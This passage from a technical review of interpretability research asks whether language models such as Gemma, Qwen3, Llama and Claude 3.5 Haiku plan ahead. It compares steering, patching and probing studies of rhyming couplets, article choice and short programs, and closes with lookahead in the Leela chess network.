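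Outside researchers can't repeat the experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku because its weights aren't public. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, tried it on two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In one test, Gemma had to complete the line "And found a hidden passage" to rhyme with "about". A feature for "around" raised the probability of that word from about 5 in 100 million to 46%, but only when injected at the last token of the prompt. The effect was largest at the last token in 70% of the 136 combinations of prompt and injected rhyme tested in Gemma.

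Jacopin first presented this as a replication. A later version of the paper corrects the claim, because further experiments showed that the same change at the line break had no effect in these models. The last token of the prompt comes directly before the rhyming word, so the rhyming word is at k=1. An improvising model would also compute its rhyme at that token, so the result is not evidence of planning in either model.

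### "An" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen studied planning over a much shorter distance, in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They call it *forward planning* when a representation causes the model to write a later token or concept, and *backward planning* when the representation also causes the model to write words that prepare for that token or concept.

In one task, the model has to choose the article that fits the noun after it. For example, "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an accountant". The dataset has 458 such descriptions of professions and objects, of which 105 need "an". In a second task, the model reads that there were five dogs and that four of them went away, and has to continue "Now there" with "is 1" rather than "are".

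| Size of Qwen3 | Writes "an" when needed | Writes "is" when needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Never | Rarely or never |
| 4 billion | Sometimes | Slightly less than half the time |
| 8 billion | More often | Always |
| 14 billion | Over 80% of the time | Always |

All the models did well when the answer was "a" or "are", but a model that always writes "a" would be right for 77% of the descriptions. The small models got the arithmetic right but didn't use the number to choose the verb, so they wrote sentences like "there are 1 dog".

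In the 14-billion-parameter model's circuit for "an", features for "accountant" activate features for words beginning with "acc", which in turn activate features that promote "an". The researchers tested such circuits by changing the planning features. Setting them to zero where a model had chosen correctly made "an" less probable, and multiplying them by five where it had not made "an" much more probable. Neither change had much effect when the correct article was "a", presumably because "a" is the default and needs no plan. Multiplying random active features didn't help.

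Most of the planning features' influence passes through other features, such as those that promote "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested this because the direction of the "accountant" feature could be similar to the output weights for "an", in which case it would raise the score of "an" directly. When they froze all the other features and changed only the planning features, the effects became much weaker.

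The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models also had planning features, and strengthening them corrected many errors. Far fewer planning features were active when these models failed to write "an" than when they succeeded. The researchers therefore describe the mechanism in mid-sized models as nascent.

The models did worse on a similar task in Spanish, choosing between the articles "el" and "la". No model chose "la" more than 60% of the time when it was needed, and changing the planning features had little effect because few were active. The active ones often responded to the English word for the object, which has no grammatical gender. These models seem to plan using separate mechanisms for particular tasks. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models first learn to plan where planning is common and reduces the loss most.

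Part of the reason may be how models are trained. At each position, the model receives the true earlier tokens, even if it would have written different ones. If it gives "a" too much probability before "accountant", it still gets "an" as input for the next prediction. The mistake increases the loss at "an" but doesn't make "accountant" harder to predict. Hanna and Ameisen expect more pressure to plan in reinforcement learning, where a model has to continue from its own mistakes.

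### Qwen3 models choose most rhymes late

For couplets, Hanna and Ameisen used 985 first lines written by Qwen3-32B, so that the models couldn't recall published poems. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time, or 80% if a matching vowel counted as a rhyme. The researchers then traced up to 100 successful couplets for each model.

In the larger models, most of these circuits involved little planning. After the first line "Fury burns where calm once stayed", the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". About halfway through the second line, features that mark an approaching line end became active. They made the model attend to the end of the first line, where it picked up features for the sound "-ayed", and these later promoted "laid". When the researchers made these line-end features five times as active near the start of the line,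 all but the smallest model rhymed more than two tokens early, sometimes repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

Another test for planning changed the rhyming sound at the end of the first line by suppressing its features and strengthening features for a sound from another couplet. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which counts as forward planning. The earlier words of the second line also changed, but that doesn't show that the models chose them to set up the new rhyme.

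To test this, the researchers removed the last word from both the original line and the changed one, then had the model complete each while still promoting the new sound. If the changed line led up to the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often there, but it was about equally successful with both lines. When the model completed the changed line without any changes to its features, it still returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time.

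This is good evidence against strong backward planning from the rhyming sound, but a sound restricts the rest of a line far less than a specific word like "rabbit" does. Many English words rhyme with "stayed", so a line can end in one of them without much preparation. The automatic search also missed many rhyme features, so some of the original plan, if there was one, may have remained after the intervention.

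A minority of the couplet circuits contained features for a particular upcoming word, such as one for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen used such features to steer the models on 100 openings from TinyStories. Larger models more often wrote a coherent phrase leading up to the word, such as "had a recurring dream". However, few outputs met every condition, and the results depended on steering strength. The researchers conclude that planning several tokens ahead is rare even at 14 billion parameters.

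### Planning and improvisation in short programs

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* turns the idea into criteria that a mostly automatic procedure can check. Let $y_n$ be the next token, $y_m$ a later one, and $w$ the direction of a feature at an earlier position. The first criterion, *future-token encoding*, is the output-layer test described earlier, with $y_m$ among the top $K$ tokens for $w$. The second, *precursor influence*, requires that replacing the state $h$ with

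$$h - \alpha w$$

for some $\alpha > 0$ changes $y_n$, changes at least one of $y_{n+1}, \ldots, y_{m-1}$, and removes $y_m$ from the output. A feature that meets both criteria counts as planning. If it encodes $y_m$ but affects the output only when $y_m$ is the next token, it counts as improvisation.

Testing every feature at every position would take about 42 million runs for a text of 100 tokens in Gemma 2 2B (the paper gives 4.2 million, apparently by mistake). The procedure therefore narrows the search:

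1. Find a circuit of 20,000 to 30,000 features that recovers at least 60% of the model's original prediction for the next token.
2. Keep the features that encode a later token, and group those at the same layer and position that encode the same one.
3. Subtract each group's directions and see whether the continuation changes as the second criterion requires.
4. Work backwards to find the earliest feature responsible.

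Given the carrot couplet, the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met both criteria. Features for sounds and for compulsion, as in "had to grab", combined to produce "habit" only at the end of the line, much as Lindsey and colleagues had originally expected for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The study also used 60 short programming tasks that this model solves. The procedure found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and was inconclusive for the other 36. One reason for an unclear result is that the later token already appears in the prompt, so the model may only be copying it. Another is that subtracting the feature makes the output meaningless.

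In a task that asks for the largest number that can be made from some digits, a feature for "sort" was active just before the model wrote "digits", the start of a command to sort them. Without this feature, the model began with "max_num =" and produced a program that failed. This is a plausible short-range plan. A less convincing case is the formula for tetrahedral numbers, $n(n+1)(n+2)/6$, where the procedure traced the model's plan for the "2" back to the word "find" in the instructions. After a fixed introduction, the task description begins "Write a function to find", so "find" comes before any mention of tetrahedral numbers. The model's state there would be the same for any function it had to find, so it can't contain a plan for this formula.

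The criteria allow such cases because one change to a program often causes many others. If subtracting a feature changes the next token, the text after it will probably change too, and a later "2" may well disappear. Subtracting random directions of the same size would show how often this happens by chance, but the criteria don't require that comparison.

The base model, which lacks the instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. The procedure found plans in the base model too, some of them for the wrong token. For the tetrahedral numbers, the base model had features for "2" and for a minus sign that led to a wrong formula, and suppressing the minus sign features produced the right one. The study concludes that instruction tuning improves the choice between plans and doesn't create planning. This conclusion is tentative because there were so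 few tasks, and the planning tasks may have been harder than the improvisation tasks.

### What counts as planning

These studies partly disagree about how common planning is because they use different definitions. Dong and colleagues use the weakest, counting a property of the response as planned if a probe can predict it from the prompt's hidden states. Hanna and Ameisen repeated Dong and colleagues' test in which a model continues a story by introducing an animal. For Llama 3 8B, probes again predicted the animal fairly well, with F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). Hanna and Ameisen then replaced the states at the prompt's last token, at every layer, with those from a story that had led to a different animal. In every model tested, the output switched to that animal less than 10% of the time, and usually the animal didn't change.

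The model could still attend to the rest of its own prompt, so the experiment doesn't rule out a plan spread over several positions. It does show that information a probe can read at the last token doesn't necessarily determine the response. The wording before the animal's name also didn't point to a particular animal. For example, one continuation introduced "a small, curious fox", but "small, curious" could describe many other animals.

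The two stricter definitions agree about "rabbit" but not about other cases. The table applies each to examples from these studies.

| Example | Hanna and Ameisen | *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* |
|---|---|---|
| "Rabbit" at the line break in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Planning | Planning |
| "Accountant" before "an" in Qwen3-14B | Planning | Not planning, since no token comes between "an" and the noun |
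| A rhyming sound in Qwen3 couplets | Forward planning only | Not planning, unless the feature encodes a particular token |
| "2" in the tetrahedral formula in Gemma 2 2B | Doubtful, since nothing shows that the feature represents this "2" | Planning |

The second row follows from the wording of the criterion, which requires a change in at least one token between the next token and the planned one. There is no token between "an" and "accountant", so the definition, read literally, excludes the shortest plans, which Hanna and Ameisen find most often. Their definition also includes concepts, whereas the other requires a token. A model that had selected the subject of a line but not its last word could therefore count as planning only under Hanna and Ameisen's definition.

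Under either definition, a planning feature can also help predict the next token. The "accountant" feature, for example, helps predict "an", so it could be both a breadcrumb and a plan. A model might therefore plan by these definitions even if training had never rewarded any position for helping a later one.

### Chosen examples, counts and missing features

By studying one couplet in detail, Lindsey and colleagues could test it in many ways. Such a study can establish that a model is able to plan, but it reveals little about how often the model does so. Larger studies found planned words in about half of Claude's poems, rare long-range planning in Qwen3's couplets, and planning in 13 of 60 programs in Gemma. These results aren't comparable because the studies used different models, tasks and definitions. All these models date from 2024 or 2025, and Hanna and Ameisen's results across model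 sizes suggest that more capable models may plan more.

The counts also depend on which features a dictionary contains. If the dictionary has no feature for a planned word, the plan may appear in the graph only as part of an error term or as several vague features. Jacopin searched one transcoder for Gemma 2 2B, with about 426,000 features, and found usable features for only 98 rhyming words. A larger transcoder with 2.5 million features covered 209 words, but an exhaustive search of it found none specific to programming or cooking. So failing to find planned words in such a dictionary is weak evidence that the model has no plan.

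The graphs also don't explain why the model attends where it does, because they copy the attention patterns from the original run. They can show what information moved from the line break to "starving" but not why the model attended to the line break. If a plan worked mainly by changing where the model attends later, the graph would miss that effect. Researchers can detect it by changing features in the original model, but only once they know which features to change.

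Dictionaries can also produce false positives. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* reports features that met both criteria even though only one of each feature's top ten tokens appeared later in the program and the rest were unrelated to the task. Such a feature probably represents several unrelated things.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by patching whole hidden states or steering with directions that don't come from a dictionary. Studies using these methods disagree about smaller models too. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) reports implicit planning even in small models, whereas *Where's the Plan?* finds that Gemma-3-27B is the only tested model that relies on rhyme information at the line break.

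## Steering and patching experiments on planned words

Steering and whole-state patching take far less work than training a transcoder, so researchers have used them to compare many open models. *What's the plan?* (Maar and colleagues) and *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui) disagree about small models, mainly because the first relies on changes to the word to be rhymed and the second on changes to the line break after it.

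### Steering couplets towards another rhyme

Maar and colleagues tested 23 models from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They chose ten rhyme families, such as the words that rhyme with "night", and collected 105 first lines for each. They used 85 of these lines to compute steering vectors and the other 20 as test prompts. To steer from family $A$ to family $B$, they took the average hidden state over the lines of each family and computed

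$$s_{A\to B} = 1.5\,\big(\bar h_B - \bar h_A\big)$$

They added this vector to the state after a single layer, at either the last word of the first line or the line break after it, and let the model write the second line. A factor of 1 would move the average state for $A$ exactly to the average for $B$, but a slightly larger factor worked more consistently. For each model and pair of families, the researchers kept whichever layer and token worked best.

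Given the line "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", Gemma 2 9B continued "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When the researchers steered it towards words that rhyme with "pain", its preferred ending became "enduring sun and rain". In most models, steered lines ended in the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines ended in the correct one. The clear exceptions were the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which rhyme poorly even without steering.

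Steering towards a particular word was less successful. Maar and colleagues steered at the line break to make lines end in "night" rather than "light", or the reverse. This changed a word's probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. The experiment was small, but it suggests that these models store a rhyming sound more than a chosen word. The features for "rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku were more specific.

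The strength of the effect is hard to compare between models. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, repeated the method on three models and found that the average difference between rhyme families had a length of 4 in Llama 3.2 1B and 116 in Gemma 2 2B, so the same factor of 1.5 gives pushes of very different sizes. Hidden states also differ in length between models, so setting each push as a fraction of the hidden state's length would be fairer.

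### Removing the first line

A new rhyme doesn't show that the model adapted the earlier words in the line to fit it. To test for this, Maar and colleagues took a finished second line, deleted its last word, removed the first line, and had the model complete what was left. Given only "And stood for years, enduring every", the model has no cue to rhyme with "brick". If it still tends to write "trick" or another word from that rhyme family, the earlier words in the line must favour such an ending. As the chance level, they used the average frequency of the other nine rhyme families in the same test.

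All the models scored above chance. Lines written under steering led back to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led back to the original one. Steering therefore changed the words before the rhyme to fit the new rhyme, as backward planning requires.

This seems to contradict Hanna and Ameisen, who found that Qwen3 models completed a changed line with the new rhyme no more often than they completed the original line with it. However, their models were still being steered towards the new sound when they completed the line. The steering might have produced the rhyme whatever the earlier words were, which would have hidden a modest contribution from those words. Removing the first line avoids this problem.

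One weakness of the test is that a line's subject can favour a rhyme without any planning. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", a model that keeps writing about birds may well end the next line with "sing". Steering partly controls for this, since the same first line led to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when the researchers steered towards "-ight". But many common "-ight" words are about light and darkness, so the steering vector may encode some of that meaning as well as the sound.

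The test's other weakness is that it doesn't measure how early the preparation starts. "Sun and" already makes "rain" likely, and a model could choose those two words when the line is nearly over. Maar and colleagues did find some earlier effects. In one couplet by Gemma 3 27B, steering changed the model's top prediction for the second word of the line. The effect may be slight, though, because when two words have nearly equal probabilities, a small shift can change which one ranks first.

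### Two attention heads in Gemma 2 9B

A transformer layer runs several attention operations, called *heads*, in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. Maar and colleagues looked for the heads that carry the rhyme from the end of the first line into the second. They steered Gemma 2 9B at the line break and examined points in the second line where steering greatly changed the prediction. They then ran the model without steering, but replaced the outputs of two heads, one in layer 30 and one in layer 31, with the outputs those heads had produced under steering.

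To measure the effect, let $d$ be the score of the first token in the steered continuation minus the score of the first token in the ordinary one. The share of the steering effect that the two heads recover is

$$\frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{unsteered}}}{d_{\text{steered}} - d_{\text{unsteered}}}$$

After "And stood for years, enduring", $d$ was −2.6 without steering, 5.48 with steering and 4.61 with only the two heads changed. Changing only these heads therefore recovered 7.21 of the 8.08 increase in $d$, or 89%. In three other couplets, it recovered 59%, 66% and 93%.

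Both heads attend to the last word of the first line and to the line break throughout the second line, but they usually have little effect on the prediction until near the end of the second line. This fits Hanna and Ameisen's finding that Qwen3 models choose most of their rhymes late. The MLPs in layers 30 to 39 then turn what the heads have copied into scores for particular tokens. The heads contribute little when the model answers questions, so the mechanism seems specific to rhyme. The percentages are rough because they come from only four examples, all from points where steering had a large effect.

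### Rhymes that probes can find at the line break

Ma and Rui first tested where a probe can predict the coming rhyme. They took the first lines of 1,200 couplets, had models write the second lines, and trained linear probes to predict the final rhyming word, which came eight tokens after the line break on average. Probes at the line break were far more accurate than their earlier probes for the token eight positions ahead (k=8) in general text, which had done no better than predictions from token frequencies.

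That comparison favours couplets, because a probe that only detects "fright" can learn that "night" often follows at the end of the next line. So Ma and Rui also compared the line break with the first token of the second line, which can attend to "fright" just as well. If the rhyme were equally easy to decode at both positions, the line break would not be special.

In Gemma 3, accuracy at the line break was higher by 0.11 at 1 billion parameters and by 0.38 at 27 billion. Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with up to 8 billion parameters showed no clear difference, but the largest ones did. Larger models therefore seem to gather more rhyme information at the line break. Ma and Rui point out that this information might just be a by-product of attending to the previous word, with nothing later in the model using it.

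### Patching the last word and the line break

To see whether models use this information, Ma and Rui patched hidden states between prompts that differ only in the word to be rhymed. In one pair, the first prompt is "She felt a sudden sense of fright, and hoped that", with a line break after the comma, and the second has "fear" instead of "fright". When they replaced the state at "fright" with the state at "fear", one model produced the line "and hoped that someone would appear". The table shows the share of completions that switched to the other rhyme when they replaced the states at all layers. Each figure comes from 100 completions, 20 for each of five prompt pairs.

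| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75% | 2% |

In the seven smaller or intermediate models not shown, patching at the line break changed the rhyme at most 7% of the time. As controls, Ma and Rui replaced the state at the last word with all zeros or with a state from an unrelated sentence about the weather. Neither produced the other rhyme more than occasionally, so damaging the state isn't enough to cause the switch.

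Patching one layer at a time shows how Gemma 3 27B differs from the other models. In its lower layers, patching the last word changes the rhyme, but patching the line break does not. Around layer 30, the effect at the last word drops sharply, while the effect at the line break rises to a peak of 63% at layer 33 (95% interval 48% to 78%). Ma and Rui call this a *handoff*. Below layer 28, the model hasn't yet copied the rhyme to the line break, so a patched state there soon receives the original rhyme from "fright". By layer 33 the copy is complete, and changing "fright" no longer alters it.

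To find the heads that make the copy, Ma and Rui ranked them by how strongly the line break attends to the last word. The top three put at least 95% of their attention on it. The researchers then isolated the route in two steps:

1. Run the original prompt with only the state at the last word replaced, and save what each chosen head writes at the line break.
2. Run the original prompt again without that replacement, and insert the saved outputs at the line break.

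Patching five heads, all in layers 28 and 30, switched the rhyme in 57% of completions, which is 90% of the 63% rate from patching the whole state. Patching random heads, heads that attend to the comma, or the MLPs in a similar way had no effect. The evidence that these five heads matter is much stronger than the evidence for the 90% figure, which is imprecise because it comes from five prompt pairs and uses the number of heads that worked best on them. A simpler version of the patch switched the rhyme in 46% of completions, and using 15 heads in the two-step version reduced the rate to 32%.

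### A remembered cue or a stored plan

The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Maar and colleagues call planning universal in models with a billion parameters or more, but they found that steering at the line break had a pronounced effect in only two models, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, whereas steering at the last word worked in every model. Ma and Rui repeated the steering on the largest model of each family. Steering at the line break changed the rhyme in 85% to 95% of lines for Gemma 3 27B at layers 30 to 40, but had almost no effect in Qwen3 32B or Llama 3.1 70B.

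They disagree about what it shows when an intervention at the last word changes the rhyme. Maar and colleagues argue that if the state there did not represent the coming rhyme, intervening on it could not change that rhyme predictably. But the state at "brick" also records that the word is "brick". Steering it towards "pain" has much the same effect as editing the prompt, so a model that selected each rhyme only when it was due would use the altered state and rhyme with "pain". The intervention could therefore succeed by changing a remembered cue, even if the model had no plan.

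The line break is a stricter test because it has no sound of its own. If changing the hidden state there changes the rhyme, the model must have moved rhyme information to the line break and used it later. That information may still be only a copy of "rhymes with brick". In Hanna and Ameisen's sense, a rhyming sound stored at the line break counts as a plan only if it also shapes the words before the rhyme. The test with the first line removed, which all 23 models passed to some degree, is better evidence of that.

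A failed patch at the line break doesn't rule out planning either. A model halfway through the line could read the cue directly from "brick", choose a rhyme, and fit the last few words to it. That would be short-range planning with nothing stored at the line break. A plan spread over several positions could also survive a patch to any one of them.

For small models, though, the evidence against a plan at the line break is now fairly strong. In Gemma 2 2B, Jacopin replaced the line break's state at every layer with the state from a poem that differed only in the word to be rhymed. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching. The two states were measurably different, so the model had recorded something about the word but didn't use it for the rhyme. Jacopin also injected a feature for "around" at the line break. The injection was strong enough to make the new line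 begin with "around" in 703 of 720 samples, but it didn't redirect the rhyme at the end.

Size alone doesn't explain which models use the line break. Gemma 2 9B uses it, but the larger Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 70B don't. Ma and Rui leave open what distinguishes Gemma 3 27B, and they didn't test Gemma 2 9B.

### "A" or "an" in answers and in running text

Choosing between "a" and "an" requires preparing over a shorter distance, and the noun determines the correct choice. Maar and colleagues paired nouns such as "eye" and "heart" and wrote questions that suggest one or the other. They then steered the model toward the other noun near the end of a question, before it began its answer. In all 23 models, this shifted the choice of article toward the one that matches the new noun. The new noun itself appeared less often than in answers to questions written for it, so the intervention captured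 only part of what determines the answer.

Here too, the steering may change the cue. If the vector makes a question about eyes resemble one about hearts, the model could work out "heart" after the question ends. It would still need information about the noun by the time it wrote "a", so the result is evidence of preparation at k=2, but not of an answer stored in the question.

A smaller experiment on Gemma 3 27B tests whether the vector carries the answer or only the form of the word before it. When asked how many keys are left after 4 of 7 are lost, the model normally answers "Now there are 3". Steering towards questions whose answer is 1 made it write "is" in 93% of samples and "1" in 58%. When the researchers put "is" into the prompt instead of steering, the model never continued with "1", so in this case the vector must have carried something about the number. But steering worked unusually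 well on this prompt. Over the whole test, it changed the number 9% of the time in one direction and never in the other.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, studied "a" and "an" in ordinary text. In late layers just before the article, the top five guesses of their version of Future Lens, described earlier, included the word after the article about 90% of the time. To test how models use this information, they first fitted a direction $d$ to the models' vectors for individual tokens, to separate words beginning with a vowel sound from the rest. They used only words whose spelling and sound agree, such as "apple" and "banana". The direction then correctly classified nearly all the exceptions, such as "hour" and "university", so it represents sound rather than spelling.

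The Future Lens map $W_\ell$ turns the state before the article into an estimate of the final state at the article, from which the noun can be decoded. Kim and Lee restricted $W_\ell$ to rotations and reflections, which the transpose undoes. They could therefore carry $d$ back to the earlier position:

$$s_\ell = \frac{W_\ell^\top d}{\|W_\ell^\top d\|}$$

The intervention sets the state's component along $s_\ell$ to its average value before the other article, which avoids the extreme values that some steering experiments use. It switched 84% to 90% of articles at the best layers. The three models had 1 to 3 billion parameters, and further tests gave similar results in a larger model and in two other languages.

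| Model and articles | Following word in top five | Same measure at random tokens | Articles switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, "a" or "an" | 82% | 45% | 86% |
| Lucie 7B, French "le" or "la" against "l'" | 95% | 57% | 75% |
| Minerva 7B, Italian "un" or "uno" | 91% | 37% | 66% |

Kim and Lee conclude that the models forecast the noun and use its sound to choose the article. The switching result doesn't fully establish this, because the noun prediction could instead depend on an article the model has already chosen. By the last layers, the state already encodes which article comes next. A map trained to predict the noun would learn that "an" precedes vowel sounds, so $s_\ell$ may largely be the direction that makes the model write "an". Moving the state along $s_\ell$ would then change the article without involving any forecast of the noun. The effect appears only in the last few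 layers, later than the forecast itself, which fits this explanation. Repeating the test after removing from $s_\ell$ any overlap with the output weights for "an" and "a" would help distinguish the two explanations.

Their test with invented words avoids this problem. Kim and Lee gave an unused token an artificial vector that resembled those of real words but matched none of them. They placed the token in a Chinese sentence and had the model translate the sentence into English, starting from "I saw". Changing only the token's component along $d$ switched the model's article from "a" to "an". No training text could have taught the model which article goes with this token, so it must have used the token's sound before writing it. Here the noun is already in the prompt, though without an English article. The experiment therefore shows that models prepare for a known word at k=2, but provides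 less evidence about how they forecast an unknown one.

### Information that is present but unused

In Ma and Rui's results for Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, probes can read information that the models apparently don't use. The same thing happens in simpler settings where researchers know what the task requires. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), probes of models trained on nested brackets could decode the depth of nesting, the distance between brackets, and which bracket had to close next. Removing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but blocking attention to the bracket that had to close next made performance collapse.

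A weak probe result can also be misleading. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in the middle layers of image models that count objects, patching the parts of an image that contain objects changed the count, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes recovered much more about the count, but patching had little effect on it. If the same is true of text, a linear probe's failure to find a later word doesn't show that the state has no influence on that word.

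A probe and a model may rely on different parts of the same hidden state. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks a probe for truthfulness into sparse-autoencoder features. The features most closely aligned with the probe changed the model's behaviour about a third as often as features chosen partly by how active they were.

### Effects that patching may create

An intervention can also produce an effect that never occurs in normal running. The risk is greatest when researchers patch only one direction of a state. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains how this happens with two perpendicular directions of length one. The first, $u$, differs between two prompts but has no effect on the output. The second, $v$, could affect the output but is the same for both prompts. Suppose the prompts differ by $\delta$ along $u$, and researchers patch the combined direction $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$.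 The state then changes by

$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt 2}\cdot\frac{u+v}{\sqrt 2} = \frac{\delta}{2}\,u + \frac{\delta}{2}\,v$$

The patch moves the state along $v$ and changes the output, even though the model uses neither direction to tell the prompts apart.

Replacing the whole state avoids this, because every part of the new state comes from a real run. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) therefore recommend it in *Whose Effect Is It?* as the reference for other methods. They found that patching a learned direction often changes the output more than patching the whole state containing it, mostly because training it rewards a large effect. Ma and Rui's 63% comes from a whole-state patch, so this objection doesn't apply to it.

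Maar and colleagues' steering vectors are averages and not trained for effect, but adding them can still create unnatural states. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a small example with a unit that computes

$$\max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

The natural states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. The unit is zero for all four. The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit's value is now 0.5, which alone makes the network answer A. Steering therefore changes the answer through a unit that is inactive in every natural state. There is no evidence that this happens with rhymes, but a high success rate can't rule it out.

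Patching the whole state at one position has a related problem, because the new state is natural by itself but its combination with the states at other positions isn't. After Ma and Rui's patch, the state at the line break carries the rhyme for "fear", while the word before it is still "fright". This conflict would never occur in ordinary text. Ma and Rui accept that the state at the line break might influence the rhyme only when it is patched in.

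Two observations by Maar and colleagues make this less likely for the Gemma models. In Gemma 2 9B, a sparse-autoencoder feature for words that rhyme with "night" is also active at the line break after a first line with that rhyme, but not at the line break after the second line, when the couplet is complete. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is active on the words but not at the line break. The models that respond to steering at the line break thus seem to represent rhyme information there even without any intervention.

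The other observation comes from blocking attention in Gemma 3 27B, which removes information without inserting any from another text. When the model couldn't attend to the last word of the first line, it still rhymed well, so the line break must already have received the rhyme information and supplied it. The model also rhymed well from the last word when it couldn't attend to the line break, so the line break is sufficient for rhyming but not necessary. Only blocking both prevented it from rhyming reliably. The model rhymed most reliably when it could attend to both positions, which suggests that it normally uses both.

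## Games, grammars and graphs in which the future is known

Games, artificial grammars and puzzles have rules that determine which continuations are correct. A couplet can end in many acceptable ways, so anyone who studies rhyme has to work out which ending a model was likely to write. In games, researchers can pick positions where only one line of play wins, much as they used the rules of Othello to work out which squares matter to OthelloGPT. They can also relabel the tokens at random in every puzzle, so that no token can be guessed from a common pairing like "York" after "New". However, some of the systems studied this way aren't language models, and the tasks demand more foresight than most text does.

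### The chess network Leela

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search through possible lines of play. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. Its tokens are the 64 squares of the board, and every square can attend to every other. It takes one position and gives a probability to each legal move, so unlike a language model, it doesn't write sequences. If moves are numbered like tokens, the move the network has to choose is at k=1, the opponent's reply at k=2 and the player's next move at k=3.

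The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles in which the player has only one winning move. They kept those where Leela assigned a probability of at least 50% to each of the player's correct moves and a much smaller network assigned none of them more than 10%. The small network also had to give the opponent's reply a high probability, because otherwise nobody could predict the third move. This left 22,500 puzzles. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White mates with a rook on h4. The first move gives up the knight, so it is good only because of the mate on the third.

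For activation patching, they made one small change to each board, such as removing a pawn. They chose changes that made Leela reject the winning move but hardly affected the small network. They then replaced the state at one square with that square's state from the changed board. At layer 10, doing this at the third move's destination (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle from any other square, excluding the changed square and the first move's destination, averaged only 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

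One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's destination square to the first move's. Setting the attention weight between these two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together. Other heads attend along the paths of a particular piece, such as a knight or a rook. In puzzles with more than three moves, the researchers stopped the heads for the piece that makes the third move from carrying information out of that move's destination. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles, whereas blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. Leela therefore seems to use information about what the piece would do after the third move.

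The researchers also trained a probe to find the third move's destination $t_3$ from the first move's destination $t_1$:

$$P(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \text{softmax}_y\big(h_y^\top U^\top V h_{t_1} + c\big)$$

Here $h_y$ is the state at square $y$, and $U$, $V$ and $c$ are learned. The probe compares each square's state with the state at $t_1$, much as attention compares keys with a query. It was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

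The random network is a weak control because the third move may be easy to guess once the first is known. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a stricter control for an image model that draws its chosen move on a picture of the board. Probes on this model's features predicted two later moves better than probes given a description of the board and the true first move. Giving the baseline the first move is like giving it "New" in the test for "York".

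Leela processes each position afresh, so it can't store the third move for use two turns later. Anything it computes about that move has to help it choose the current move or estimate who will win. The rook on h4 is therefore like "accountant" before "an", and it isn't evidence of pre-caching. Leela's training also favours lookahead more directly than training on text does, because the network learned to match the results of a search that had examined later positions.

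### Longer lines and overruled solutions

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found weaker signs of the fifth and seventh moves in Leela. Patching had a strong effect when the opponent captured on the square of the player's third move and the fifth move was to a different square, but the effect was barely visible when the fifth move was to the same square as the opponent's fourth.

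Leela's lookahead can make the correct move more probable even when Leela ends up playing another. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) applied a version of the logit lens to Leela and collected 8,648 puzzles that an intermediate layer solved but the final layer got wrong. A probe could still find the third move in up to 79% of these puzzles, compared with 90% of those that Leela solved. Cutting the attention weight that Jenner and colleagues had identified still made the correct move less probable. But the last layers shifted the output toward safer moves, and steering Leela to give less weight to the opponent's threats recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions.

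### Planned pushes in Sokoban

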